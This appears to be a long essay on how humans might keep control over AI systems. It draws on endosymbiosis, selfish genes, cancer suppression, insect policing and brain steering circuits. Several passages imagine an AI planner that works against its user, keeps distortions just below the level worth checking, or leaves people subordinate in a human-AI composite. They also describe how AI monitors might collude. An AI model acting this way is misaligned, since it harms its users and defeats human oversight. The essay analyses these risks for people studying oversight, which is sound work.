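The host also gained access to the bacterium's energy. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, and a protein in the mitochondrion's membrane sends ATP out in exchange for its spent form. The gene for this protein is in the nucleus and seems to have evolved in the host. The bacterium that causes typhus, a parasite related to mitochondria, has a different transporter that takes ATP from the cell it infects.

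Host proteins can start regulating a symbiont (the inner partner) long before it becomes an organelle. The Microbiologist describes host-made proteins in a bacterium that lives inside a single-celled flagellate. One resembles a protein that pinches mitochondria in two when they divide, and another can break down bacterial cell walls. According to Eva Nowack, who worked on the study, these proteins let the host cell "gain control over the symbiont".

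*Control* here means that the host's reproductive interests determine how many symbionts it has, what they receive, when they divide and whether they can leave. The archaeon's descendants gained control because they ended up with the genes and the protein-making machinery.

### Mutual benefit or exploitation

In 2017, Patrick Keeling and John McCutcheon described endosymbiotic relationships as power struggles, often with the host exploiting its symbiont. They argued that biologists had too readily accepted the view, often found in textbooks, that endosymbiosis is a fair exchange in which the host gets energy or nutrients and the symbiont gets food and shelter.

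Keeling's research group studied *Euplotes*, a single-celled pond organism that dies without certain bacteria. UBC Science's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017) reports that *Euplotes* repeatedly takes in these bacteria from the water, then later discards them and takes in fresh ones. The bacteria's genomes deteriorate inside the host, and the researchers found no benefit to the bacteria from living there, a position Keeling compared to being on death row.

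Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019), in *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, argue that exploitation may often precede mutual benefit. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, doubt that either side has to benefit, since two species may become unable to live apart and still do no better than before they met. Lynch and colleagues suggest that the mitochondrion may have started as a parasite, and dispute the common view that it gave early complex cells much more energy.

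Settling the matter would require comparing each partner's success inside the relationship with its success outside. That is impossible for mitochondria, which can no longer live alone. Mitochondria are so numerous that, by biologists' usual measure, the bacterial lineage has done very well, even though it no longer controls its own activity. A person who lived long and comfortably with an AI planner that ignored her wishes would be in a similar position.

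### Rationing algae and implanting bacteria

Some endosymbiotic partners can still live apart, so researchers can compare how they do together and alone. *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled pond organism, houses green algae that give it sugar and oxygen in exchange for nitrogen. Lowe, Minter and colleagues (2016), in *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, grew the two together and separately at four light levels, from darkness to bright light, with plentiful or scarce bacterial food for the host.

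In the dark, hosts with algae died faster than they multiplied. In the brightest light, they grew 2.1 times as fast as hosts without algae when food was plentiful, and 5 times as fast when it was scarce. The number of algae per host peaked in dim light and was lowest in the brightest. This pattern suited the host but not the algae. The host needs fewer algae in bright light because each one makes more sugar, whereas algae living alone became steadily more abundant as the light got brighter.

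The experiment comes close to the adapted counterfactual test. More light changed the number of algae that was best for the host, and the actual number changed accordingly, even though the opposite change would have been better for the algae. Bright light can damage algae, but the algae that lived alone showed no sign of damage. Algae inside a host used light less efficiently, which suggests the host was restricting their nitrogen. A few algae escaped and lived freely in the water, but only at light levels where the host gained nothing from keeping them.

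Lowe and colleagues found no condition in which both partners benefited. They acknowledge that predators or parasites might make shelter more valuable in a real pond, and they did not establish how the host adjusts the number of algae it holds. One way is by digesting some of them, which *The closed nutrient recycling system in the Paramecium-Chlorella photosymbiosis* reports the host does continuously, and more when it is starved or in the dark.

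Yet the exploiter may be the one that loses its independence. Minter, Lowe and colleagues found that the *Paramecium* is more likely than its algae to evolve until it can't live alone. One partner can therefore control another that it needs. The music teacher could become helpless without her planner and still decide what it did, as long as she could still ration and remove it, much as the host can with its algae.

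Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, created a new endosymbiosis by injecting bacteria into the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* with a microscopic hollow needle. They first tried *E. coli*, but the fungus built internal walls that stopped the relationship from developing. They then tried *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica*, which naturally lives in other strains of the fungus. A few of the new host's spores contained the bacterium, but these spores did badly.

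Giger and colleagues repeatedly selected the spores that contained bacteria and grew the next generation from them. Over several generations, the handicap became far smaller and the fungus accumulated mutations. The host had adapted to the bacteria, but only because the experimenters discarded every lineage that lost them. *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium* reports a similar shift in another artificial pair, from antagonism to a relationship in which one partner benefits and the other is largely unaffected.

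In the natural version of this partnership, the bacterium has considerable power over spore production, which its own transmission depends on. It travels to new hosts inside the fungus's spores, and *Deazaflavin metabolite produced by endosymbiotic bacteria controls fungal host reproduction* reports that the fungus can't reproduce vegetatively if antibiotics remove the bacterium. The fungus doesn't depend on the bacterium completely, because *Light restores sporulation in Rhizopus microsporus cured of its endosymbionts* found that light can get fungi without the bacterium to make spores again.

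Sullivan (2017), in *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, calls such relationships addictive. A symbiont works its way into a basic process in the host, "creating a need where none previously existed". Removing the symbiont then harms the host, but that is poor evidence that the host benefited from acquiring it. Likewise, if a person can't manage without an AI after ten years of using it, that is poor evidence that they benefited from adopting it.

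### Conflicts that maternal inheritance creates

Even mitochondria have not come fully under their host's control. In most animals and plants, offspring inherit mitochondria only from their mother but nuclear genes from both parents. A male therefore passes on none of his mitochondria, however many offspring he has.

Many plants produce both seeds and pollen, and pollen usually carries no mitochondria to the next generation. A mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen can spread if the plant puts the saved resources into seeds. Suppose that an ordinary plant produces 100 seeds and fathers another 100, while a plant without pollen produces 110 seeds. The mitochondria in the sterile plant leave 10% more copies. But each parent passes on half of its nuclear genes to a seed, so a nuclear gene can expect

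50 + 50 = 100

copies from the ordinary plant, and only 55 from the sterile one.

The conflict intensifies as the mitochondrial gene spreads. If 90 of 100 plants make no pollen, the plants produce 90 × 110 + 10 × 100 = 10,900 seeds, and each of the ten that still make pollen fathers 1,090 of them on average. A nuclear gene in one of these ten leaves 50 + 545 = 595 copies, nearly 11 times as many as in a sterile plant. Any nuclear gene that restores pollen production therefore has a large advantage. Biologists have found many such *restorer genes*, most of which encode proteins that enter the mitochondria and block or destroy the sterility gene's RNA.

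Seed companies use both kinds of gene. Male-sterile maize lets them cross two varieties without removing the pollen-bearing tassels by hand, and a restorer gene from the other parent makes the farmer's crop fertile. By 1970 most American maize carried the same type of sterility-causing mitochondria. The sterility gene in these mitochondria also made plants vulnerable to a fungal disease, which destroyed about 15% of that year's crop.

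Mitochondria can also harm males without benefiting. A mutation that damages sperm but has no effect in females doesn't reduce the number of mitochondria passed on, so selection in females won't remove it. Biologists call this *mother's curse*. Innocenti, Morrow and Dowling (2011) gave fruit flies with the same nuclear genes five different types of mitochondria. The type of mitochondria affected the activity of many nuclear genes in males, mainly in the reproductive organs, but very few in females.

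Human family records fit the same pattern. In 2017 Milot and colleagues studied a mitochondrial mutation in Quebec that can cause blindness and traced it to a woman who arrived from France in 1669. Over nearly three centuries, males with the mutation left fewer descendants, largely because more of them died in infancy. Females with the mutation did not leave fewer descendants, and it did not become rarer.

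Pollen sterility is comparable to a planner that gains from working against its user. Mother's curse is more like a planner whose designers never measured some part of the user's life. If training rewarded only her health and punctuality, her friendships could suffer from neglect, and nothing in the training would correct it.

### *Wolbachia* and the sabotage of rivals

Insects inherit the bacterium *Wolbachia* through the egg, as they do mitochondria, so males do not pass it on. *Metabolic Contributions of an Alphaproteobacterial Endosymbiont in the Apicomplexan Cardiosporidium cionae* cites estimates that it infects 25–70% of insects, and describes its order as probably the closest relative of mitochondria. Different strains kill male embryos, turn genetic males into females, or make females reproduce without mating. Killing males can increase the number of bacteria in the next generation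 if it leaves more food for their infected sisters.

The most common manipulation, *cytoplasmic incompatibility*, harms insects that don't have the bacterium. An infected male's sperm kills the embryos of an uninfected female, but an infected female can mate successfully with any male. Suppose that infection makes a female lose 5 of her 100 eggs, that incompatibility kills every affected embryo, and that a fraction p of males is infected. An uninfected female can then expect 100(1 − p) surviving offspring, while an infected one can expect 95. The infection declines if p is below 0.05 and spreads if p is above it. At p = 0.2, for example, an uninfected female can expect only 80 surviving offspring, so the infection spreads even though its hosts lose 5% of their eggs.

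A harmful strain would therefore have trouble getting started. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, point out that strains that cause cytoplasmic incompatibility have to improve their hosts' reproduction to spread at first. They add that biologists often assume harm to hosts without demonstrating it, and that theory predicts weaker incompatibility over time. An AI product could spread in a similar way, winning its first users by helping them and later users because life has become difficult for people without it.

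### When symbionts cooperate

Lynch and colleagues' model explains why the route of inheritance matters so much. Symbionts compete with one another inside each host, where the greediest do best. Hosts also compete, and those with generous symbionts do best. Large numbers make selection more reliable compared with chance, so the outcome depends on how many hosts and symbionts there are. Symbionts evolve to help their hosts when

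Nα > β(K + 2Nm)

Here N is the number of hosts and K is the number of symbionts in each. A small increase in a symbiont's generosity improves its host's reproduction by α and reduces the symbiont's success against its neighbours by β. The chance that a host takes in a symbiont from elsewhere in a given generation is m.

Suppose that K is 100 and β is ten times α. If every symbiont comes from the host's parent, m is 0 and cooperation evolves when the number of hosts, N, exceeds 1,000. If one host in twenty takes in an outside symbiont each generation, the condition becomes N > N + 1,000, which no population can satisfy. Symbionts that can move between hosts depend less on the success of any one host.

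A symbiont can be better than its rivals at colonising hosts but benefit them less. *Symbiotic Escherichia coli strains can better colonize host stinkbugs* describes *E. coli* strains that researchers bred in the laboratory to live in stinkbugs. These strains outcompeted the natural symbionts in colonising the insects but did less to help them reproduce. Similarly, an AI planner that is best at attracting users might be worse for them than the one it replaces, though people can read reviews before they choose.

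### Could people become the mitochondria?

The origin of complex cells is an example of a *transition in individuality*, in which formerly independent units become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. Other examples are genes joining into chromosomes and single cells joining into animals. In 2025 the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed that humans and AI could go through such a transition, with people providing reproduction and energy and AI serving as the centre for information. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) summarises their suggestion that people could become subcomponents of an entity coordinated by AI.

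In *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025), Hochberg says that this would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He notes that in many earlier transitions the parts lost some autonomy, but the transitions produced more complex and stable forms of organisation. People who hope to be more than a stable part of a larger system may not find this reassuring.

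Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes three ways humans and AI systems might come to form a new individual. In one, AI systems persist without copying themselves, as large language models do when companies retrain them, and affect which people do well. This alone wouldn't create a new individual, because only humans would reproduce. In another, AI systems copy themselves with variations and form partnerships with people, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their hosts. These AI lineages could develop interests that conflict with human ones, so the partnership would need ways to police them.

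The remaining possibility is that children inherit AI from their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already pointed out that this requires only copying algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. If law or custom guaranteed this copying, families would pass on human-AI pairs. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual that arises from within a single lineage, since people made the AI. Transmissible cancers show that a body can produce a new evolving lineage, although those lineages still harm their hosts.

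However the pairing starts, the composite itself has to reproduce. Pairs must differ, offspring pairs must resemble their parents, and some kinds of pair must leave more offspring than others. Rainey thinks businesses could meet these conditions too. If a company's routines and accumulated knowledge were encoded in a portable AI, someone could copy the AI to a new office, where it would recruit and train new staff. Competition would favour the business–AI composites that copied themselves best, and these might keep employees only as long as those employees complied with the AI.

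Rainey warns that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that begins a transition will hold the leading position. Selection would act on the composite regardless of which component had built the other, so people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate.

### Generations, copies and updates

Natural selection on families with AI would be very slow. Suppose 1% of families have a kind of AI that gives them 5% more children than other families. It would take about 94 generations for half of all families to have it, because families without it start out outnumbering those with it 99 to 1, and 1.05^94 is about 99. At 25 years per generation, that is more than 2,300 years. A business–AI composite that copied itself once a year would need about 94 years with the same advantage, and between 11 and 12 years with a 50% advantage. Rainey's argument is therefore much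 more urgent for companies than for families. For companies, it also overlaps with the argument that competition pushes human oversight aside.

Selection also depends on differences that last. If a manufacturer sends the same update to every planner each month, a child's planner will soon resemble her neighbour's more than the one her grandmother used. Families might then have nothing distinctive to pass on, and the manufacturer would determine how the planners changed. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* presents Rainey's work as a way to recognise such a transition, not a forecast of one.

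Even a composite that evolved as a unit might not have goals of its own. A lichen, for example, reproduces as a partnership of fungus and alga, but this does not show that the partnership has goals. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) asks what further organisation would make an evolutionary individual a cognitive one as well.

People can also set terms for human-AI systems that evolution did not set for endosymbiosis. No one protected the bacterium when its genes began moving to the nucleus, but a law could forbid a company to make an AI the only holder of the company's records, or require that a family be able to replace its planner without losing the information it holds. The fungus experiment shows how much an outside party can achieve by deciding which pairs continue. An AI company could put users in the mitochondrion's position with a single update,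 without waiting for selection.

Mitochondria provide most of a cell's usable energy, but this gives them no control over the cell, because proteins encoded by nuclear genes carry that energy out of them. The *Paramecium* governs its algae partly because it can withhold nitrogen from them. Rainey and Hochberg expect people to provide the energy in a human-AI composite, but people who built and ran the power stations would have that kind of influence over an AI only if they could still cut off the supply.

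## Genetic and cancer research on rogue parts within organisms

A mouse has more than 20,000 genes and billions of cells. Some of them could leave more copies of themselves by working against the rest, yet most mice function as if all their parts had the same interests. The mechanisms that make this possible might also help a person joined to an AI pursue a single set of goals.

A *selfish genetic element* is a stretch of DNA that increases its own transmission but harms the organism carrying it. Mitochondrial genes that stop plants from making pollen are one example. Biologists found the first cases almost a century ago, but in *Selfish genetic elements*, Ågren and Clark (2018) date wider interest to 1980, when two papers argued that DNA can spread without helping its carrier.

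### Genes that cheat at inheritance

A mouse has two copies of most chromosomes and passes one of each pair to every offspring, normally at random. A *meiotic driver* is a gene, or group of linked genes, that makes the chromosome carrying it more likely than the other copy to be passed on.

Suppose that an ordinary mouse has 100 offspring. A gene on only one of its two chromosomes reaches 50 of them. A driver reaches a larger fraction, k, but reduces its carrier's offspring by a fraction s, so it reaches 100k(1 − s) offspring. While the driver is rare, almost every carrier has just one copy, and the driver spreads if this number exceeds 50, which means

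2k(1 − s) > 1.

With k = 0.9, the driver spreads if it reduces the carrier's offspring by less than about 44%. If s is 0.4, for example, the carrier has only 60 offspring, but 54 of them inherit the driver. *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives* (Madgwick and Wolf, 2021) traces an equivalent condition to the biologist Egbert Leigh.

The best-known driver in mammals is the *t* haplotype, a block of linked genes in house mice. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, it produces a poison that impairs the tails of sperm without *t* and an antidote that protects sperm with it. *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse* reports laboratory crosses in which 90% of offspring inherited *t* from fathers with one copy, compared with 52% from mothers with one copy, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. If k is 0.9 in males and 0.5 in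 females, it averages 0.7, and the largest loss of fitness that *t* can cause and still spread falls to about 29%.

*t* doesn't take over completely, because mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant. As *t* becomes more common, carriers mate with each other more often, and more mice inherit two copies. Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026), in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, report that between 0% and about 30% of the mice in a population carry it. *t* may also affect the whole animal's behavior. Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, found that carriers were more likely to leave home. Leaving could help *t* by taking males away from crowded places, where females mate with several males and carriers' sperm compete badly. However, carriers in the experiment were no more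 likely to leave when their surroundings were crowded.

PSR is a small extra chromosome that travels in the sperm of the jewel wasp. In this species, fertilised eggs normally become daughters with two sets of chromosomes, and unfertilised eggs become sons with one. *Ability of a selfish B chromosome to evade genome elimination* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2023) describes how PSR alters the father's other chromosomes so that the embryo loses them when its cells start to divide. PSR survives alongside the mother's chromosomes. Because the embryo now has only one normal set, it becomes a son, who passes PSR on in his own sperm.

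PSR discards the father's other genes, so they leave no descendants through these offspring. The condition for drivers assumes that a driver loses whenever its carrier's other genes do. PSR avoids that loss, so the condition sets no useful limit on it.

### Transposons and the RNA that restrains them

Transposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves into new places in the genome. Most human DNA descends from them. *Cooperation, competition and enforcement in transposon evolution* (Davies, Ågren and Foster, 2026) models what would happen if transposons could evolve to copy themselves faster and nothing suppressed them.

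How far natural selection favours faster copying in transposons depends on whether they share their copying machinery. In some families, each transposon helps to make an enzyme that can copy any member of the family. If a genome has n members, a transposon that contributes more gets only 1/n of the extra copies. In the model, natural selection favours faster copying in these families only while the rate is below roughly 1/(2n) per generation, or 0.005 with 100 members. Other transposons copy only themselves, and their limit is 1/2, however many there are. Actual rates are typically between 0.00001 and 0.001.

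In simulations, transposons that copied only themselves became steadily more active until their hosts died out. Sexual reproduction makes this possible because it usually separates a new copy from the original within a few generations, so the original escapes most of the harm the copy does to its host. Davies and colleagues estimated this harm from published data and found that it would have to be 200 times worse to prevent extinction by itself.

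Hosts in the model survive by suppressing transposons. Animals do this largely with *piRNAs*, short RNA molecules that match the transposons' sequences and guide proteins to cut up the transposons' RNA. piRNAs can also stop transposons from making RNA. When a transposon jumps into certain regions of the genome, the cell starts making piRNAs against it.

When researchers disabled this system in male mice, transposons multiplied in the cells that sperm come from, so the mice could not make sperm. Weakening it in fruit flies increased RNA from some transposons in the ovaries up to 30-fold.

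The outcome also depends on the kind of suppression. When simulated hosts could only switch transposons off, the transposons evolved to be more active and the hosts evolved stronger suppression, until the burden of suppression drove the hosts extinct. When hosts instead destroyed the transposons' RNA, the two reached a stable balance, because each successful copy then required so much RNA that further activity no longer benefited the transposons. Real transposons have also evolved ways to escape suppression. Some in primates have lost the stretch of DNA that a suppressor protein attaches to, although this makes them less active.

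### The parliament of genes

Leigh suggested in 1971 that a genome resembles a parliament. A selfish element gains at the expense of nearly all the other genes, which greatly outnumber it and would all benefit from suppressing it.

*Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (Scott and West, 2019) tests this argument mathematically. It models genetic elements that gain by distorting a trait of the organism, such as the proportion of daughters among its offspring. Following Leigh, it uses *cabal* for the genes that gain from the distortion and *commonwealth* for all the others. A gene that suppresses the distortion spreads if suppression reduces the organism's number of offspring by less than the distortion does. If suppression reduces that number by 1%, a distortion that reduces it by 0.5% will persist, but a suppressor will spread against one that reduces it by 5%.

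The more an element distorts the organism, the more strongly natural selection favours suppressing it, and the sooner it usually disappears. Weak elements tend to evolve towards the threshold at which a suppressor spreads, because stronger distortion gets more copies of them made until then. Distortions in organisms therefore end up either small or temporary.

Scott and West also considered the delay before a suppressor appears. Averaged over a long time, the distortion is approximately

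d × r × θ/(1 − θ).

Here d is the distortion that an unsuppressed element causes, and θ is the cabal's share of the genome. The ratio r compares how often a gene in the cabal gives rise to a new distorter with how often a gene in the commonwealth gives rise to its suppressor. In women, the genes that would gain from having more daughters make up about 4% of the genome. If r is 1, the average distortion is 0.04/0.96 of d, or about 4%. If distorters arose 24 times as readily as suppressors, the average distortion would equal d, cancelling the majority's advantage in numbers.

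Fruit flies provide an example of a suppressor. Males with an active *Dox* gene produce few working sperm with a Y chromosome, so more than 80% of their offspring are daughters. This imbalance is rare in nature because a second gene, *Nmy*, makes small RNAs that silence *Dox*. Presgraves and colleagues explain that *Nmy* is a modified copy of *Dox*. Crosses between fly species sometimes produce very uneven sex ratios because they separate a hidden distorter from its suppressor.

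### Drivers that have lasted

Scott and West left out transposons, as well as drivers that kill rival sperm without gaining from any change in the organism. Suppressors do stop some of these. Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025) examined 90 strains of fruit fly in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter* and concluded that widespread suppressors had halted a sperm-killing driver in a natural population.

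But that driver is more than a million years old, and the *t* haplotype may be two million. A family of drivers in yeast has lasted more than 100 million years, according to *The wtf meiotic driver gene family has unexpectedly persisted*. Madgwick and Wolf suggest that a driver is hardest to suppress if one sister cell kills the other midway through the divisions that produce sperm or spores. Biologists don't yet know whether the ancient drivers work this way.

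A suppressor can also be selfish. Most suppressors protect all of an organism's sperm or spores, including those that don't inherit the suppressor. *A suppressor of a wtf poison-antidote meiotic driver acts via mimicry* describes a yeast gene that protects only the spores that inherit it. The driver's poison still kills other spores, which gives the suppressor its own advantage.

### Cancer as failed suppression

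Almost every cell in an animal's body inherits the same genes from one fertilised egg, and most cells can pass those genes on only by helping the body reproduce, so they have a strong common interest. But within the animal's lifetime, a mutant cell that divides faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants, and over many divisions these can become a cancer.

Tumour suppressor genes make this less likely. The best known, *TP53*, makes a protein that responds to damaged DNA by stopping the cell from dividing or causing it to destroy itself. Because these genes are inside the cells they control, a mutation can disable them, and many human cancers have lost a working *TP53*. The immune system adds a check from outside the cell by killing some abnormal cells.

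Larger and longer-lived animals should need better suppression, since they have more cells that could go wrong and more time for it to happen. In a simple model that the biologist Vincent Lynch (2025) describes in *Peto’s paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, cancer risk is proportional to body size and to the sixth power of lifespan, because a cell needs several mutations to become cancerous. People have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, so their risk should be

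1,000 × 30⁶,

or more than 700 billion times as high. It is nowhere near that. Biologists call this puzzle *Peto's paradox*, after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

In *Cancer risk across mammals*, Vincze, Colchero and colleagues (2021) used records of 110,148 zoo mammals from 191 species to examine how cancer risk varies with body mass and life expectancy. A species with twice the body mass had about a 3% lower risk of dying from cancer, and one with twice the life expectancy had about a 25% higher risk. Neither effect was statistically significant, whereas the simple model predicts a 64-fold increase when lifespan doubles.

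Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, counted cancers found after death in 263 species of mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians. Larger species had more cancer, contrary to the paradox. But birds and mammals with a history of rapid change in body size had less cancer than their size alone would predict.

Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Butler and colleagues had misunderstood the paradox. Peto asked why large animals don't have vastly more cancer, so a modest increase doesn't resolve the paradox. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, made the same objection. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology*, reanalysed several datasets and found that larger mammals had more malignant tumours but a lower risk of dying from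 cancer. They stress that the estimates are very uncertain, because researchers have examined only a few dozen animals of most species.

The dispute is therefore mostly about whether cancer rises slightly with size or not at all. Either way, large animals get far less cancer than would be expected from their number of cells, which suggests that they have evolved better suppression. Elephants have about 20 copies of *TP53*, whereas humans have one from each parent, and damaged elephant cells are unusually likely to destroy themselves. Other species have different defences, and *Variable Gene Copy Number in Cancer-Related Pathways Is Associated With Cancer Prevalence* lists better immune systems, fewer mutations and differences in tissue structure among the possible explanations.

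### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A cancer normally dies with the animal it came from, but a few have survived by spreading to other animals. Tasmanian devils pass on living tumour cells when they bite each other's faces, and the cells grow in the new animal. Two such cancers have arisen separately in the species. *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* describes the first as threatening the species with extinction.

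Dogs spread another cancer mainly by mating. According to *The role of MHC genes in contagious cancer*, it arose in a dog or wolf more than 10,000 years ago and has reached every continent. Clams, mussels and cockles can catch cancer cells from seawater, and one of these cancers has moved from one species to another.

Transmissible cancers no longer depend on the survival of any one animal. The immune system should recognise cells from another individual as foreign, but the first such cancer found in Tasmanian devils largely fails to display the molecules that would identify it. Like PSR, these cancers have lost the shared fate that normally limits how much harm a part can do to the whole and still benefit.

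### Policing in insect colonies

Honeybee workers can't mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Biologists measure the workers' interest in these males by relatedness, the share of genes two animals have in common through recent descent. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son and 0.25 to the queen's son. If the queen has mated equally with ten males, a worker's average relatedness to another worker's son is only 0.15. Each worker therefore does best if she lays eggs herself and stops the others from doing so.

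Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher tested this in 1989 by placing eggs from workers and queens in honeybee colonies. The workers removed other workers' eggs much faster than queens' eggs. This policing is so effective that only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son. Ratnieks and Tom Wenseleers later compared ten species of bees and wasps and found that fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where policing destroyed more of the workers' eggs. This fits the idea that enforcement discourages defection, although a comparison of so few species can't rule out other causes.

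In Steven Frank's 1995 model, policing can spread even when members of a group are not closely related. If policing leaves members little to gain from competing with each other, each does best by making the whole group do well. Ågren, Davies and Foster argued in a 2019 review that such enforcement is central to cooperation at every level, from genomes to partnerships between species. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that remove the enforcement, such as those in which mice without piRNAs become unable to make sperm.

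Policing fails if the police can't recognise an offender. Some Cape honeybee workers in South Africa lay unfertilised eggs that develop into females, and other honeybees often fail to remove these eggs. Since 1990 the descendants of a single such worker have spread like a transmissible cancer through colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, where they reproduce instead of working, until the colony collapses.

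### When the suppressor is one person

Genes can suppress a rogue element because there are many of them, they share an interest, and they can change as fast as it does. The music teacher and her planner are only two parts, so neither can form a majority against the other. If two halves of a genome were in conflict, θ would be 0.5, and the formula would give an average distortion of d even if suppressors arose as readily as distorters.

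The planner might not share her fate either. If its maker sells it to a million people, the product can do well even when one of them does badly. It would then be more like the devils' cancer, which can spread to another animal, than like a gene that has to share a body with the others.

The teacher's biggest disadvantage may be speed. In flies, distorters and suppressors both change over generations, and one suppressor spread through a population in about five generations. A company could update the planner every month, and the planner itself might adjust within seconds. Distorters can't foresee the result of becoming stronger, so they evolve past the point where selection favors suppressing them. A planner that could foresee it might keep each distortion just too small to be worth the teacher's time to check. These distortions could still add up over many decisions.

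Adding AI systems could make up for some of these disadvantages. *Nmy* began as a copy of the gene it silences, and a company could similarly use a copy of the planner to check the planner's advice at the same speed. But the copy might have the same aims, or use its position for its own benefit, like the selfish suppressor in yeast. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023), in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement*, point out that enforcers powerful enough to punish others may also be able to exploit the people they protect. In their model, enforcers can keep each other honest by tracking reputations and punishing those who fail to do their job. This requires several enforcers who can observe one another.

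The planner's other users may be the teacher's closest equivalent to a parliament of genes. They would share her interest in finding the planner's biases, and by comparing its output they might notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. They would have to find that pattern before the next update changed it.

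## Brain circuits and implants that steer behaviour

Parts of the human brain differ greatly in intelligence, and the more intelligent parts don't obviously direct the rest. Elon Musk has argued for merging with AI on the grounds that if a simple part of the brain can direct a much more intelligent one, people might be able to direct an AI attached to both.

### Musk's three layers

Musk made the argument in full on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019. He divided the brain into two layers. The limbic system, or "monkey brain", produces impulses such as hunger, anger and sexual desire, and the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, does the thinking. He argued that "the dumb thing controls the smart thing", because the cortex works constantly to satisfy the limbic system, which doesn't understand what the cortex is doing.

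His example was sex. People have put a stupendous amount of thought into sex that can't lead to children, which Musk called a bit silly, and they did it because it makes the limbic system happy. He had already said in *Human Civilization and AI* (2018) that most of the cortex's computing power goes into this kind of service. From there he reasoned as follows:

1. The cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system but mostly serves it.
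2. The two work well together, and Musk has never met anyone who wanted to delete either.
3. A third layer of digital superintelligence, far more intelligent than the cortex, could therefore also coexist peacefully with both.

Musk put the chance that Neuralink would let people merge with improving AI systems at only "above zero percent", and hoped that better implants would raise it. He expected the machine to do nearly all the adapting, because software changes much more easily than neurons do. The roboticist Noel Sharkey called the idea of such a merger "nonsense", according to Brown in *Elon Musk says Neuralink could bring A.I. ‘superintelligence’ to the brain*.

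If Musk is right, the brain is another coupled system in which the more capable part doesn't take over. But before expecting an AI to serve people in the same way, we would need to know how the simpler part of the brain controls the more capable one, and whether engineers could connect an AI to a person by the same means.

### An outdated map and what survives of it

Musk's layers resemble those of the triune brain theory, which the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed from the 1960s. In this theory, evolution wrapped a limbic system around a reptilian core and later added the neocortex on top. Steffen, Hedges and Matheson (2022) explain why the theory is wrong in *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune*. All vertebrates have the same basic brain regions in different proportions, much as an elephant's trunk is a modified snout rather than a new organ. Emotion and thought aren't confined to separate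 regions either. MacLean placed the hippocampus in the limbic system, but its main known role is in memory, and the cortex is active during emotional responses.

*Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* describes the layered account of the brain as long discredited among neurobiologists, though psychology textbooks still repeat it. According to *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, researchers have never agreed on which parts make up the limbic system.

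Musk's claim can be restated without the layers. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain by whether a part has to learn its job. In *Two subsystems* (Byrnes, 2026), the *learning subsystem* makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus and amygdala. Its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has reactions that the genome specifies. When the body is short of food, for example, the steering subsystem produces hunger and starts rewarding the cortex for finding something to eat. Byrnes's division splits Musk's limbic system, because it groups the hippocampus and amygdala with the cortex.

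Byrnes compares the brain's reward signal to the one engineers use to train software. The same learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go, depending on what earns a reward. He suggests that a squirrel's cortex learns to bury nuts and a human's learns to seek status partly because their brainstems reward different things. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk, describes a similar idea its writer proposed in 2016, that evolution built many specific signals to train different parts of the cortex.

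The steering subsystem lacks knowledge in much the way Musk describes. It can react to a taste or to a dark shape growing overhead, but it has no concept of debt, popularity or soy sauce. A goal such as getting out of debt therefore needs the steering subsystem to supply the drives and the other subsystem to supply the concepts.

*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* challenges such a division, arguing that cortical and other regions work and evolve together so closely that researchers can't assign thinking to either. This objection is stronger against Musk, who assigns thinking to the cortex, than against Byrnes, whose main question is where motivation comes from. Researchers can test part of Byrnes's answer by changing a steering signal in an animal and seeing what it then pursues.

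### Hunger on demand

AgRP neurons are a small group of cells in the hypothalamus that become more active when an animal goes without food. Leptin, a hormone released by fat cells, makes these neurons less active. In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson altered these neurons in mice so that light would activate them, then shone light into the brain. Without any training, the mice began to eat voraciously within minutes, but they did not drink more. Activating about 800 neurons, roughly one in 90,000 of those in a mouse's brain, was enough to cause this. Mice ate more if they had more light-sensitive neurons or received faster pulses of light.

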